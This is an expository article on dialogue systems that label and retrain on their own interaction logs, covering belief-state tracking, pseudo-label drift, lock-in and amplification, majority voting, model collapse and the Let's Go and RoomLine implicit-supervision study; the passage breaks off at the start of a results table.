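# Self-training on a dialogue system's own interaction logs, and the amplification of its errors

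## What it means for a dialogue system to train on its own logs

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person in speech or text. Some dialogue systems carry out a task, such as finding a restaurant or giving bus times, while others will talk about anything. In use, a system accumulates an interaction log, which records what the user said or typed, what the system inferred, what it did and what the user did next. These logs soon grow too large for any staff to annotate. One remedy is to have the system annotate its own log, using its estimates of what each user wanted or whether the user was satisfied, and then train it on the result. This method takes little human labor and sometimes works well. But some of the estimates are wrong, and training gives them the same weight as correct ones unless they are flagged in some way.

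### A restaurant request, turn by turn

*Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (Ni, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes the traditional task-oriented system as a pipeline of four modules: language understanding, state tracking, a policy that chooses the next action, and language generation. A telephone system adds a speech recogniser at the front.

The recogniser may well get this wrong. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) put word error rates at 15% to 30% in many everyday settings, such as public spaces and cars. Recognisers therefore often pass on several scored hypotheses, called an N-best list. For this caller, "Australian food" scores 0.5, "Austrian food" scores 0.3, and other readings share the remaining 0.2. The understanding module turns each hypothesis into values for slots, each of which is one item of the user's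 goal, here the type of food or the part of town.

The state tracker then updates the belief state, which is the system's probability distribution over what the user wants at that turn. With no earlier evidence, the belief about the food slot matches the scores, with 0.5 for Australian, 0.3 for Austrian and 0.2 for anything else. The policy uses this whole distribution to choose what to do next. It could reasonably ask the caller to repeat the request, ask "Did you want Australian food?", or go ahead with the top guess. Suppose it goes ahead and tells the caller about an Australian grill in the centre.

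"No, Austrian," says the caller. Young and colleagues give the rule by which a tracker absorbs this new evidence. For a goal that stays the same from one turn to the next, it reduces to

new belief in *s* = η × P(*o* | *s*, *a*) × old belief in *s*

where *s* is a possible goal, *a* is the system's last action, *o* is what the recogniser has just delivered, and η is whatever constant makes the beliefs sum to one. (The full rule has a further term for the chance that the goal has changed.) Say that the recogniser's new output has probability 0.6 if the caller wants Austrian food and 0.1 if the caller wants anything else. The products are 0.05 for Australian, 0.18 for Austrian and 0.02 for the rest, which rescale to 0.20, 0.72 and 0.08. The right answer has overtaken the wrong one. This is the main attraction of a belief state: a single recognition error does limited damage so long as the correct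 hypothesis keeps turning up in the list.

The log now holds the audio, both N-best lists, both belief states, the offer of the grill and the caller's objection, but it has no field for what the caller actually wanted.

### How a chat model differs

A chat model, meaning a language model that answers in free text, has none of these separate parts. Ni and colleagues describe generative dialogue systems as ones that map the user's message and the conversation so far to a reply. For example, a user might type "somewhere Austrian in the centre for my parents, nothing too grand", and the model will suggest some restaurants. The probabilities it computes are for the next piece of text, and it keeps no explicit list of how likely "nothing too grand" is to mean a price limit or a quiet room. Its interpretation shows only in the restaurants it recommends, and the log contains the text of the conversation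 without a record of what the model took the user to mean.

A developer who wants a label must therefore ask for one, usually by giving the finished conversation back to a language model and asking whether the user got what they wanted, or which of two replies was better. The model's answer then plays the same role in training as the telephone system's belief state. But the telephone system recorded its belief during the call, while the chat model's judgement is produced afterwards, by whichever model and version the developer uses.

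### Plenty of logs, few labels

Carnegie Mellon University's Let's Go system gave out bus times by telephone in Pittsburgh. By 2014 it had answered more than 200,000 calls from the public (Williams, Henderson and colleagues, 2014, *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series*). One of the policy-training methods that Young and colleagues review needs around 100,000 dialogues. Developers usually can't persuade people to hold nearly that many with a half-trained system, so they use simulated users. A public service collects real conversations on that scale in its normal operation.

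A human annotator's label adds knowledge that is missing from the system's own ranking of interpretations, as Williams and colleagues show with a short example. A system asks which part of town the user has in mind, and the user answers, "The north uh area". The understanding module's best guess, with a score of 0.2, is that the user wants North African food; the correct reading, the north of town, scores 0.1. The state tracker repeats the mistake. An annotator can supply the correct label, "area: north", from what the user said, while the system has only its recogniser's output.

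That knowledge takes a lot of work to get, because somebody has to go through each conversation turn by turn. In *Lifelong Learning Dialogue Systems*, Liu and Mazumder (2020) list manual effort, including labelling, among the reasons dialogue systems are hard to scale. They add that no amount of collected data covers every way of phrasing a request, so even a well-trained chatbot often does poorly in practice. Annotators can also miss things, since a transcript may not show whether the caller was happy with the restaurant or had just given up.

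The competition that Williams and colleagues describe, in which research teams ran rival state trackers on the same recorded dialogues, gives a rough idea of how accurate a system's own labels would be. In its second round, the best trackers reached about 78% accuracy, against 72% for a baseline. Speech recognition errors limited any tracker using the understanding module provided to 85%. If a tracker as accurate as the best ones labelled a similar log with its top guess every time, about one label in five would be wrong, and a better tracker working from the same hypotheses could correct only some of these errors.

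### The self-training loop

Self-training means training a model on labels that the model itself has produced, once or in repeated rounds. Researchers often call these pseudo-labels; "self-generated labels" means the same thing. *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training* (2023) sets out the general loop, which in plain words runs as follows:

1. Train the model on a small labelled set.
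2. Run it over the unlabelled examples and record how confident it is about each.
3. Pick some of those examples by a fixed rule, such as a confidence threshold, and take the model's top answer as the label for each one picked.
4. Move them into the labelled set, retrain, and repeat until the unlabelled examples or the permitted rounds run out.

The idea dates back to at least 1965, when Scudder, in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a pattern detector that used its own output instead of a teacher. He found that it never settles on the optimal detector but performs almost as well in any practical case. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied self-training to words with two meanings. For "plant", he began with 188 of 7,538 passages, in which the word "life" or "manufacturing" indicated the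 meaning, and the program then labelled the others in rounds. Across twelve such words, his best version averaged 96.5% accuracy.

Yarowsky's program could withdraw a label, whereas in the four steps above a label is permanent once the model accepts it. If the program's confidence in an example later fell below the threshold, the example went back to the unlabelled pile, and a later round could label it differently. Even with this safeguard, Yarowsky warned that a strong clue could become entrenched as a sign of the wrong meaning, and he added two more techniques to dislodge such clues.

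### Three sources of a label

The label for an utterance can come from more than one part of a dialogue log, and the Austrian restaurant example shows that these labels can differ greatly. The simplest source is the system's belief at that moment. After the caller's opening sentence, "Austrian food, somewhere in the centre", the system's top belief was Australian food, so the training data would label that sentence as a request for Australian food. A model trained on enough such entries will make the same mistake with more confidence.

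A developer can instead label the log using the system's belief from later in the conversation. By the end of the second turn, the system's belief in "Austrian" was 0.72, and using that belief to label the opening sentence gives the correct label. This works only if the user wants the same thing throughout. In the second round of the tracking competition, users changed their goal in about 40% of dialogues. In one dialogue printed by Williams and colleagues, the user hears of a cheap café in the north and then asks for something similar in the south. Labelling that whole conversation with the final belief would wrongly replace every earlier, correct "north" with "south".

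The remaining source of labels is the system's interpretation of the user's reaction. The reply "No, Austrian" is evidence that offering the grill was a mistake, and it also gives the right answer. Many reactions indicate only whether the system was right. A caller who hangs up has probably not found a restaurant, but hanging up doesn't reveal which cuisine they wanted. The system can also misinterpret the reaction. A speech recogniser may mishear the caller's "no", and a chat model may well take an exasperated "great, thanks a lot" at face value. These labels are therefore still self-generated, although they are based on evidence from outside the system.

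Users can be wrong too. Liu and Mazumder want chatbots to ask people directly for the knowledge they lack, for instance by offering a list of possible actions when a command has failed. They concede that some people will answer carelessly or try to mislead the system, so they propose holding each new item in a buffer until a set number of other users, picked at random, have confirmed it. This makes the system more reliable on facts and commands that many users share, but it helps less with questions about what a particular caller wanted on a given evening.

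### The system's actions decide what enters the log

A dialogue system helps write its own log, so its choices affect the data it later trains on. Yarowsky's program, by contrast, sorted 7,538 existing passages, and its mistakes could not change their wording. If the policy had asked "Did you want Australian food?", the log would contain a yes or a no about one specific hypothesis, which is convenient to learn from. If it had asked the caller to repeat the request, the log would contain a second recording of the word "Austrian". Instead it acted on its guess. A less patient caller would have hung up at that point, and no words in the log would have contradicted "Australian".

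Deploying a new tracker changes the conversations that the system has. To reflect this in their competition, Williams and colleagues drew the test dialogues from a dialogue manager (the component that chooses the system's actions) that did not appear in the training data. Young and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty in learning a policy from recorded dialogues, which often lack the variety needed to learn a policy much different from the one that collected them.

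In a deployed system, each round of self-training can change both the labels and the conversations to be labelled next. A system that has learnt to mistake "Austrian" for "Australian" will offer more Australian grills, and what it learns next depends on how callers respond and whether the labeller catches the error. The mistake may fade as corrections accumulate, or it may lock in by producing labels that preserve it. The system's behaviour may also drift, changing from round to round without evidence from users to support the changes. Or the error rate may grow with each round, which is amplification in the strict sense.

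### Four questions

Systems that train on their own logs differ considerably in their exposure to these outcomes, and four questions reveal most of the differences.

A training label taken from the system's belief at the time of a mistake tends to repeat the mistake, while a label based on a later belief or the user's reaction might contradict it.

A dialogue system's log may contain evidence that the system did not produce, such as a correction, a rephrased request or a completed purchase. Its presence in the log does not guarantee that training will benefit from it, because a labelling procedure can discard or misinterpret it.

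If the same model both labels the logs and trains on them, an error it learns in one round can affect the labels in the next. A frozen labeller, which developers leave unchanged while the system trains, avoids this feedback, but it keeps making its own errors for as long as it is in use.

Many experiments consist of a single round of self-training, with accuracy measured before and after. A gain in accuracy is evidence that the labels were useful on balance, but it doesn't show what would happen in the tenth round, when earlier rounds would have helped shape most of the conversations in the log.

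## How errors drift, lock in or grow when a system labels its own data

What happens to a wrong label over ten or fifty rounds of self-training depends largely on how developers turn the system's predicted probabilities into training targets in each round, and which targets they keep. Small invented examples can show the effect of each choice, because we can change a single step and see how the numbers change.

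### Training on the full belief

*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) defines one round of self-training as the search for a new model *f* that minimises

sum over *x* of loss(*f*(*x*), *h*(*x*))

where *x* runs over the unlabelled inputs, *h*(*x*) is the old model's output for an input, and the loss measures how far the new output lies from it. The old model is itself a candidate for *f*. If the labels are its complete probabilities, it already fits them perfectly, and training has nothing to correct.

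Suppose a developer uses the restaurant system's whole first belief (0.5 Australian, 0.3 Austrian, 0.2 anything else) as the target, which makes it a soft label. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient on each answer's score is the model's probability minus the target. Here the two are equal, so the gradient is zero and repeated training on the example doesn't change the system's belief. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) prove more generally, in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, that with soft labels the current parameters already minimise the loss.

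*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) shows that the same holds on average for a language model that trains on text sampled from its own distribution. A single sample pushes the model in some direction, but the expected push equals the gradient of the sum of all the model's probabilities, which is zero because they always sum to one.

Any systematic change must therefore come from a departure from this ideal. The most common departure is to harden the label, replacing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with 1, 0 and 0. The gradient is then −0.5 for "Australian", and one training step of size 1 moves the beliefs to 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14, although the label added no new information about the caller. Filtering has a similar effect. If a judge discards half of the sampled "Austrian" answers, the remaining samples favour "Australian" by 59% to 18%. A developer can also reuse a label from one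 context in another, for example by using a tracker's later belief as the target for an earlier turn. Finite samples add noise. The log may also contain outside evidence, such as the caller's "No, Austrian", and only this evidence adds new information about what the caller wanted.

### Drift: chance alone can fix an error

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to some question 30% of the time. In each round it answers the question 50 times, and the developer then refits it to match exactly the mix of answers it gave. The first round would contain 15 wrong answers on average, but 12 or 18 would not be unusual, and the model's new share of wrong answers would then be 24% or 36%. The next round starts from that new share, which has no tendency to return to 30%.

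The expected share of wrong answers is still 30% after any number of rounds. But once the share in a run reaches zero or 100%, it stays there, because the model no longer produces the other answer, and every run eventually reaches one of those two states. For the average over many runs to stay at 30%, the wrong answer must take over completely in 30% of them. Population geneticists use the same model for the chance spread of a gene, and their standard approximation puts the average time to reach one of the two states at about 60 rounds here. That time is proportional to the number of samples per round, so with 5,000 samples it would be around 6,000 rounds. Only samples that bear on the same question count, though, and a bus information line with a million logged calls may have only 50 about a particular side street.

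Whether a test detects this drift depends on how it scores answers. At the start, the right answer is the most probable one on all 100 of 100 such questions, so a system that always gives its top answer scores 100%. When the drift ends, the system scores about 70% and is certain of every answer. But a test that scores one randomly sampled answer per question would show about 70% both before and after the drift.

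### Lock-in: hard labels and majority votes

Hard labels remove chance from the process. If the model gives a wrong answer 60% probability and the right one 40%, the wrong answer becomes the only target, and a model that fits its targets fully gives it 100% probability after one round. Gentler training reaches the same result more slowly. From then on, every label the model produces for this question repeats the mistake.

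Developers often try to make labels more reliable by sampling several answers and taking the majority. This works when the model is usually right. When there are two possible answers and the model is usually wrong, it makes the labels less reliable. If each vote is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right 35% of the time with three votes, 32% with five and about 5% with 64.

Repeated rounds compound the effect. If the developer labels each round's data by three-vote majorities and the model reproduces the resulting mix, the share of right answers falls from 40% to 35%, then to 28%, 20%, 10% and 3%. A model that starts at 60% right improves by the same amounts, reaching 97% after five rounds. Voting thus makes the most common answer more common. With more than two possible answers, the right one can lead with well under half the votes if the wrong votes are spread among several answers.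 Voting is therefore most likely to reinforce an error when the model gives the same wrong answer repeatedly, as when a recogniser transcribes "Austrian" as "Australian" every time a caller says it.

### Amplification: what a judge lets through

Instead of training on everything, a developer can have a judge select the attempts that seem to have gone well. The share of accepted examples that really are correct, the label precision, is

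precision = *ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*)

where *a* is the system's accuracy, *r* is the share of right attempts that the judge accepts, and *w* is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The table follows a judge with *r* = 90% and *w* = 10% through 1,000 attempts by systems of different accuracy.

| System's accuracy | Right attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Label precision |
|---|---|---|---|
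| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The judge is the same in every row, but if a system becomes less accurate, perhaps because callers have begun to ask about a new bus line, its training data still get worse. The rows could also describe different parts of one log. A developer who measures 90% precision on common requests still knows little about the precision on a rare cuisine that the system gets right one time in ten.

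Falling precision does not by itself mean a growing error rate. The judge's selection multiplies the odds that an example is right by *r*/*w*, which is nine here, so even the weakest system in the table trains on data that are five times as accurate as its own attempts. It should improve unless training loses more accuracy than selection adds. For the error rate to grow through selection alone, the judge must accept wrong attempts more often than right ones. A judge that counts short calls as successes could do this. If callers who hear the right bus time often stay on to ask about the return trip, while those who hear the wrong one hang up, the judge might accept 60% of right attempts and 90% of wrong ones. A system that starts at 80% accuracy and reproduces the accepted mix would then fall to 73%, 64%, 54% and 44% over four rounds.

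A model that checks its own labels is at particular risk of preserving its errors, because whatever led it to a wrong label may also lead it to accept that label. Researchers call the result confirmation bias, which *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as wrong pseudo-labels reinforcing a model's existing mistakes, so that errors persist or accumulate. The usual defence is to accept only labels above a confidence threshold. However, the examples this excludes tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, and they show where that boundary should be. In a restaurant log, they would include many of the "Austrian" calls. The threshold may therefore make the accepted labels more accurate while increasing selection bias.

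Jiang and colleagues tried to recover the discarded examples in image classification by training a second network to correct their labels and select the useful ones. With 100 labelled photographs in 100 categories, this cut the error rate of one thresholding method from 38.1% to 34.9%. Returning the selected examples with their original labels led to a higher error rate than leaving them out, so the uncertain examples helped only when their labels were improved.

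### When self-training provably helps

Errors can fade without outside evidence if enough correct labels surround them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) give conditions under which this must happen in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They treat two inputs as neighbours if small changes, such as a little noise, could make them identical. A class has expansion factor *c* if any small set of its examples has a neighbourhood at least *c* times as probable as the set. A patch of wrong labels in such a class must border a larger region of correct ones.

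The new model learns to match the old model's labels and also to give neighbours the same answer. Keeping the patch wrong would then mean contradicting an even larger number of correct labels next to it, so the best overall fit corrects most of the patch. The theorem requires that the old model mislabel less than a third of every class and that the expansion factor exceed three. It then guarantees

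new error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × old error + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × *μ*

where *μ* bounds the share of examples so close to another class that a small change would alter their true label, and *c* is now the smaller of the expansion factor and one divided by the worst class's error rate. Say that the old model is wrong on 20% of each class, the expansion factor is six and *μ* is 1%. Then *c* is five, and the new error is at most 10% + 2.5%, or 12.5%.

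*Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes related guarantees for simpler models, including one that a linear classifier will converge on the truth if it has a suitable starting point and enough unlabelled data. The example of the misheard cuisine would meet few of these conditions. If the recogniser transcribes "Austrian" as "Australian" in most requests for Austrian food, the system mislabels far more than a third of that class, and most neighbours of a mislabelled example are also mislabelled. The theorem of Wei and colleagues also assumes a fixed supply of inputs, whereas a deployed system changes the conversations it will later label.

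Kumar and colleagues analyse inputs that change a little from round to round. They bound the loss (a score from 0 to 1 that is never below the error rate) for linear classifiers that separate most examples with a margin, provided each change is smaller than that margin. The bound at least doubles with each shift. The actual loss can also grow quickly, from 1% to at least 32% after 12 shifts in a case they construct. If the inputs do not change, the loss grows at most linearly, so a starting loss of 1% could reach at most 13% after 12 rounds. These are worst cases. For two well-separated, bell-shaped clusters and unlimited data, they prove that a good initial classifier stays optimal as the clusters move.

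In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier trained on nearly upright images correctly classified 32% of digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Self-training directly on the rotated digits raised accuracy to 33%, while self-training through a series of slowly increasing rotations raised it to 88%. Accuracy was only 34% when the intermediate sets instead mixed nearly upright digits with a growing proportion of fully rotated ones, with no angles in between. The gradual series resembles a slow change in the phrasing of a dialogue system's callers, while the mixed sets resemble the arrival of callers from a new city.

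Hard labels were essential in a separate comparison on the same digits, giving 84% accuracy against 44% for soft labels. Removing regularisation, the constraints that stop a model from fitting its labels too exactly, left accuracy at 46%. Hardening therefore lets a mostly correct classifier follow its data when its leading answer is right, but it makes the mistake permanent when the classifier gives a wrong answer 60% probability.

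### Majority votes in practice

Test-time reinforcement learning uses majority voting to train a model on unlabelled questions. In the version that Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) examine in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a language model samples 64 answers to a question, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and training rewards the samples that agree with it. Liao and colleagues explain that when a wrong answer wins the vote, the reward makes it more frequent, so it wins the next vote more easily. They found that the share of questions on which a wrong answer wins rises sharply with difficulty.

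Yet training on majority-vote labels raised the scores of all five models tested on all three mathematics benchmarks. A small model specialised in mathematics went from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. If each question had only two possible answers, a model that was right a third of the time on each would have collapsed, because the wrong answer would usually win the vote. The probable explanation is that wrong answers to mathematics problems vary, so the correct answer can win with less than half the votes. Before any training, the most common of 16 answers from this model was already right on 65.0% of the problems.

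On logic puzzles, by contrast, training on majority votes lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. The model must decide whether each of two characters always lies or always tells the truth, so there are only four possible answers. A wrong answer can therefore gather votes more easily, though Liao and colleagues do not test this explanation and the fall is small. When they gave extra votes to answers that passed a logic solver's check, accuracy rose to 78.5%. Many slots in a dialogue system, such as the part of town, have a similarly short list of values, and no solver can check what a caller meant.

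An imperfect checker can still help. On the mathematics problems, a model translated each solution into a program and compared the program's output with the answer. For the small mathematics model, these checks were right only 73% of the time, but counting a verified answer as five votes still raised the model's score on a set of competition problems from 15.8% to 20.8%. Discarding every unverified answer was less reliable, because the vote could no longer override the checker's mistakes.

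### How hard to train on the labels

The developer also decides how closely the model fits its own labels in each round. Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) varied this in *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* by training a speech synthesiser for 3, 10 or 50 passes over the data between labellings. The synthesiser started from a few human labels and followed the usual self-training loop, labelling its own training recordings by which words the speaker stressed or which emotion the voice conveyed.

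Training for fifty passes over the data made results worse in both tasks. With 1% of the stress data labelled by people, the F1 score of the self-generated labels fell from about 0.45 to 0.24, where 1 means no missed or false labels. Ten passes gave the most consistent results. Sanders and colleagues cite earlier findings that neural networks learn simple patterns first and memorise noise later. By this explanation, a model trained for too long memorises occasional wrong labels and repeats them in the next round of labelling. The human-labelled recordings stayed in the training set throughout but did not prevent the decline.

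The amount of human labelling at the start also mattered. With 50 labelled recordings for five emotions, self-training brought no improvement. This fits the arithmetic of the judge and the theorem of Wei and colleagues, both of which need a reasonably good start. With 5% of the emotion data labelled, a single round raised the score from about 0.35 to over 0.45. With 20% labelled, self-training no longer helped. A model that has already learnt the task has less to gain from its own labels.

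More unlabelled data can also lower accuracy. Kulkarni (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, had a small model describe clothes, watches and suitcases from an online shop's photographs. The model generated seven answers with reasons for each attribute, and an answer became the label if more than half of the seven agreed on it. Repeated training on these labels raised accuracy from 75.1% to 78.5% with 1,000 listings, but lowered it to about 66% with 5,000.

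Kulkarni then used the same consensus labels to train the model to prefer an answer that matched the consensus over one that did not. With 5,000 listings this reached 85.7%. Kulkarni suggests that plain self-training kept concentrating the model's probability on a few similar answers and so reinforced its early mistakes. The preference method skips any listing on which all seven answers agree, because there is no pair to compare. This may have helped, since the model gets no further training on the cases where it is already most certain, but the experiment does not isolate this effect.

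### Accuracy can hold while confidence goes wrong

Sumit and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions. After each round, they tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions from another source. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident, the group a developer would rely on when accepting only high-confidence labels.

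Sumit and colleagues traced the model's growing confidence to two departures from exact sampling. The model trained on each of its answers twice, and the sampling procedure cut off unlikely words. This cut-off left only the most likely word available at 73% of steps at the start and at 90% after five rounds. The entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, fell by 60% over four rounds. Entropy stayed flat when the model trained on each answer only once and no words were cut off, as the zero-gradient argument predicts, but they ran this version only once.

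They also tested confidence filtering once, training the model only on the more confident half of its answers. It ended 4.6 percentage points overconfident, while a model trained on a random half ended close to where it began. One run is weak evidence, but one would expect overconfidence when a model's training answers are selected by its own confidence.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is a related failure in which generated text replaces human text in the training data. Over successive generations, rare content disappears and performance eventually declines, a result for which Sumit and colleagues cite Shumailov and others (2024). The drift example shows how rare content can disappear. An answer with a 1% share is missing from a batch of 50 samples about 60% of the time, and if the next model trains only on that batch, the answer is permanently lost.

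A system that only labels its log faces less of this risk, because the callers' sentences still come from people. The log can keep the full variety of human requests while the system attaches the same wrong value to many of them. A chat model that trains on its own replies faces both risks.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024; also summarised by Sumit and colleagues) reply that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated data to the human data instead of replacing them. The arithmetic of drift supports this. If developers start with 50 human answers, 30% of which are of one kind, and in every round add 50 generated answers and refit the model to the whole collection, each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total. However many rounds follow, the typical departure from 30% stays at around five percentage points, and that kind of answer never dies out.

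Accumulating data preserves the errors in the original mix, so if the 30% were wrong labels, they would stay. A dialogue service also accumulates human sentences far faster than human labels, and the labels are what would keep its estimates of what callers want from drifting. Mixing in human data does not keep a model's confidence calibrated either. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, their model ended up 19 percentage points underconfident.

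### Telling improvement from drift

To tell whether repeated self-training is helping, a developer needs a fixed, human-labeled test set that the system never trains on. The test should score the answers users would actually receive, since sampled answers can hide drift. Sanders and colleagues sensibly selected the round whose labels were most accurate on held-out recordings, but a score on those same recordings would overstate that round's accuracy because they were used to choose it. The final score should come from a second set that is not used until the end.

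A developer should track calibration as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone would have missed most of what happened to the model of Sumit and colleagues. Ordinary calibration error can also miss the change. Their model began with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 57%, so its confidence had little room to rise and its calibration error hardly changed. They therefore rescaled the starting model's confidence to match its accuracy and applied the same scaling to the later models. By this measure, five rounds of standard self-training made the model 4.9 percentage points overconfident. Rescaling again could correct most of this shift, but it would not restore the accuracy lost among the most confident answers.

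The third measure is label precision, which people estimate by checking a random sample of the accepted examples in each round. With 400 checked examples and a precision of 90%, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Rare requests need separate samples because the overall figure can hide errors in them.

Checking some rejected examples too is useful because, together with the share of attempts that the judge accepts, they can show whether the system or the judge has become worse. If precision falls from 90% to 69%, the system's accuracy may have dropped from 50% to 20% under the same judge, as in the table above. Or accuracy may have stayed at 50% while the judge began to accept 40% of wrong attempts instead of 10%. The accepted examples look equally bad in both cases, so they alone can't show whether the developer has to repair the system or the judge.

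## Labels taken from users' yes and no answers: the Let's Go and RoomLine study

Bohus and Rudnicky (2007), in *Implicitly-supervised learning in spoken language interfaces*, used callers' answers to confirmation questions as training labels. In one example, Let's Go, the Pittsburgh bus information line, asked a caller where they were leaving from. The caller said "the airport", but the recogniser produced "Liberty and Wood". When the system asked whether that was correct, the caller said no, which showed that the system had misunderstood the previous turn. Bohus and Rudnicky called this approach implicitly supervised learning because the supervision comes from answers that callers already give to keep the conversation on course.

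The labels train a confidence model, which estimates the probability that the system has understood a turn correctly. This estimate helps the system decide whether to check what it heard. Usually, an annotator has to mark thousands of turns as understood or misunderstood to train such a model. A caller's "no" marks a turn as misunderstood without an annotator, but it doesn't identify the right stop, so it can't be used to train the recogniser to get the stop right.

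### From an answer to a label

The labelling rule applies to explicit confirmations, which are questions that only check a value the system has just recognised. The system labels the previous turn as understood if it recognises "yes" or an equivalent in the reply, and as misunderstood if it recognises "no" or an equivalent. Otherwise, it assigns no label.

Bohus's doctoral thesis, *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (2007), also requires that the turn receiving the label not itself be a reply to an explicit confirmation. Without this condition, if the system failed to understand the caller's first "no" and repeated its question, a second "no" would count against the first "no" instead of against "the airport".

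The user's answer is evidence from outside the system, but the system must recognise it before it can become a label. In an example from Bohus, the system correctly heard "Forbes and Murray" and asked the caller to confirm it. The caller said "yeah", the recogniser produced "no", and the labelling rule marked a correct turn as a mistake.

### Two systems, two confirmation policies

Bohus and Rudnicky tested the rule on recorded conversations from two systems. The Let's Go calls came from the system's first month of public service, when it answered the transit authority's customer line outside business hours. Because conditions were noisy, it explicitly confirmed every piece of information it accepted.

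The other system, RoomLine, took telephone bookings for 13 conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon. Its data came from a study in which 46 people each carried out up to ten set tasks. RoomLine used an older confidence model to decide how to respond to each turn. It rejected turns that scored below 0.3, explicitly confirmed those from 0.3 to 0.5, implicitly confirmed those from 0.5 to 0.8, and accepted those above 0.8. An implicit confirmation repeats the value while moving on to the next question ("starting at two p.m.... until what time?"). But for a fifth of the turns above 0.3, RoomLine ignored the score and chose at random among accepting, confirming implicitly and confirming explicitly.

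| | Let's Go | RoomLine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 617 | 484 |
| User turns | 6,029 | 8,037 |
| Turns the system misunderstood | 30.9% | 18.9% |
| Explicit confirmations | 2,594 | 1,412 |
| Labels produced by the rule | 1,998 | 976 |
| Share of turns labelled, as stated | 33.1% | 10.8% |
| Labels that agreed with human annotators | 82.5% | 89.9% |

(RoomLine's own counts give a coverage of 12.1%, slightly more than the stated 10.8%.)

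### Why some labels were wrong and others missing

Misheard answers probably explain only a small part of RoomLine's label errors. Bohus counted the replies to explicit confirmations in 449 sessions from the same user study. When the value being confirmed was right, the system recognised a "yes" 87% of the time and a "no" 1% of the time. When the value was wrong, it recognised a "no" 61% of the time and a "yes" 1% of the time. So fewer than 2% of the replies it recognised as a yes or a no gave the wrong answer about the value, while about 10% of RoomLine's labels were wrong.

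The rest may arise because the system asks the user to confirm only one value, while the label covers the whole turn. A user who asked for a room on Thursday at two could truthfully confirm "Thursday" even if the system had misrecognized the time.

Recognised negatives are also less reliable than recognised affirmatives. *Predicting Barge-in Utterance Errors by using Implicitly Supervised ASR Accuracy* (Komatani and Rudnicky, 2009) studied a bus information line in Kyoto that confirmed everything it recognised. The system was correct on 97.4% of the 9,301 replies it recognised as affirmative and 87.4% of the 2,295 it recognised as negative. It often told callers to answer yes or no, so less constrained replies might well be harder to recognise.

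Users don't always say "no" to a wrong value. In Bohus's transcripts, only 72% of replies to a wrong confirmation contained a negative, and in most of the others the user repeated the right value. Once recognition errors were included, the rule could label about 88% of the right confirmations but only 62% of the wrong ones. Mistakes made up 19% of the confirmed values but about 15% of those that received a label, so the labelled set made the system look more accurate than it was.

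Bohus's extra condition leaves all replies to confirmation questions unlabeled. In Let's Go, this excludes as many as 43% of the turns, although the system needs confidence scores for them too.

### How good was the resulting confidence model?

Bohus and Rudnicky measured their models with the Brier score, the average of

(*y* − *C*)²

where *y* is the model's probability that the system understood a turn, and *C* is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. A model that gave "Liberty and Wood" a confidence of 0.9 would incur a penalty of 0.81, against 0.01 if the caller had really said it. Lower scores are better. The score rewards calibration, but it also rewards telling good turns from bad ones. A model that gave every Let's Go turn a 69% chance of being right would be well calibrated and useless for deciding which turns to check.

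The baseline in the study behaves like this uninformative model. Its score of 0.2156 matches giving every turn the same probability of being misunderstood, although Bohus and Rudnicky describe it as always predicting the majority class. The thesis puts the share of misunderstood turns at 31.4% for this purpose, and a constant probability of 0.314 would score 0.314 × 0.686, or about 0.215. Always predicting "understood" would score 0.314.

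The trained models used logistic regression, which combines many clues into one probability. The clues included the recogniser's scores, the pitch of the caller's voice and how well the reply fitted the system's question. On Let's Go, a model trained on the system's own labels scored 0.1443 and a model trained on human labels for every turn scored 0.1200. Both scores come from held-out turns with human labels. The share of the gap that self-labelling closed is

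(0.2156 − 0.1443) / (0.2156 − 0.1200) = 0.0713 / 0.0956 = 75%

Rescaling the model's probabilities using 100 human-labelled turns improved its score to 0.1390, closing 80% of the gap. Such a small sample can help because label errors distort probabilities in a fairly regular way. If 17.5% of labels were flipped at random, a turn the system had certainly understood would appear only 82.5% likely to have been understood, and rescaling can largely correct this.

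Bohus's thesis has figures for two other options that need little new labelling. A model trained on 100 human-labelled turns alone closed 49% of the gap, far less than self-labelling did. A model from an earlier Let's Go prototype, rescaled with 100 labels, scored 0.1445, almost exactly the same as self-labelling, but it depended on a corpus of 4,667 human-labelled turns from the prototype.

In a later note, Bohus and Rudnicky reported a small flaw in these experiments. Their program chose which clues to include by scoring them on the whole dataset, including the held-out turns, although it set each clue's weight from the training turns alone. Experiments without the flaw gave similar results on several problems, and Bohus and Rudnicky believe that their general findings stand. The flaw could inflate the scores of all the trained models, so it probably affects their absolute scores more than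 the differences between them.

### Separating label errors from selection bias

Bohus and Rudnicky then trained control models, each with one feature of the training data changed, to find out why self-labelling fell short. The scores for both systems are below; the RoomLine figures come from the thesis.

| Training data | Let's Go | RoomLine |
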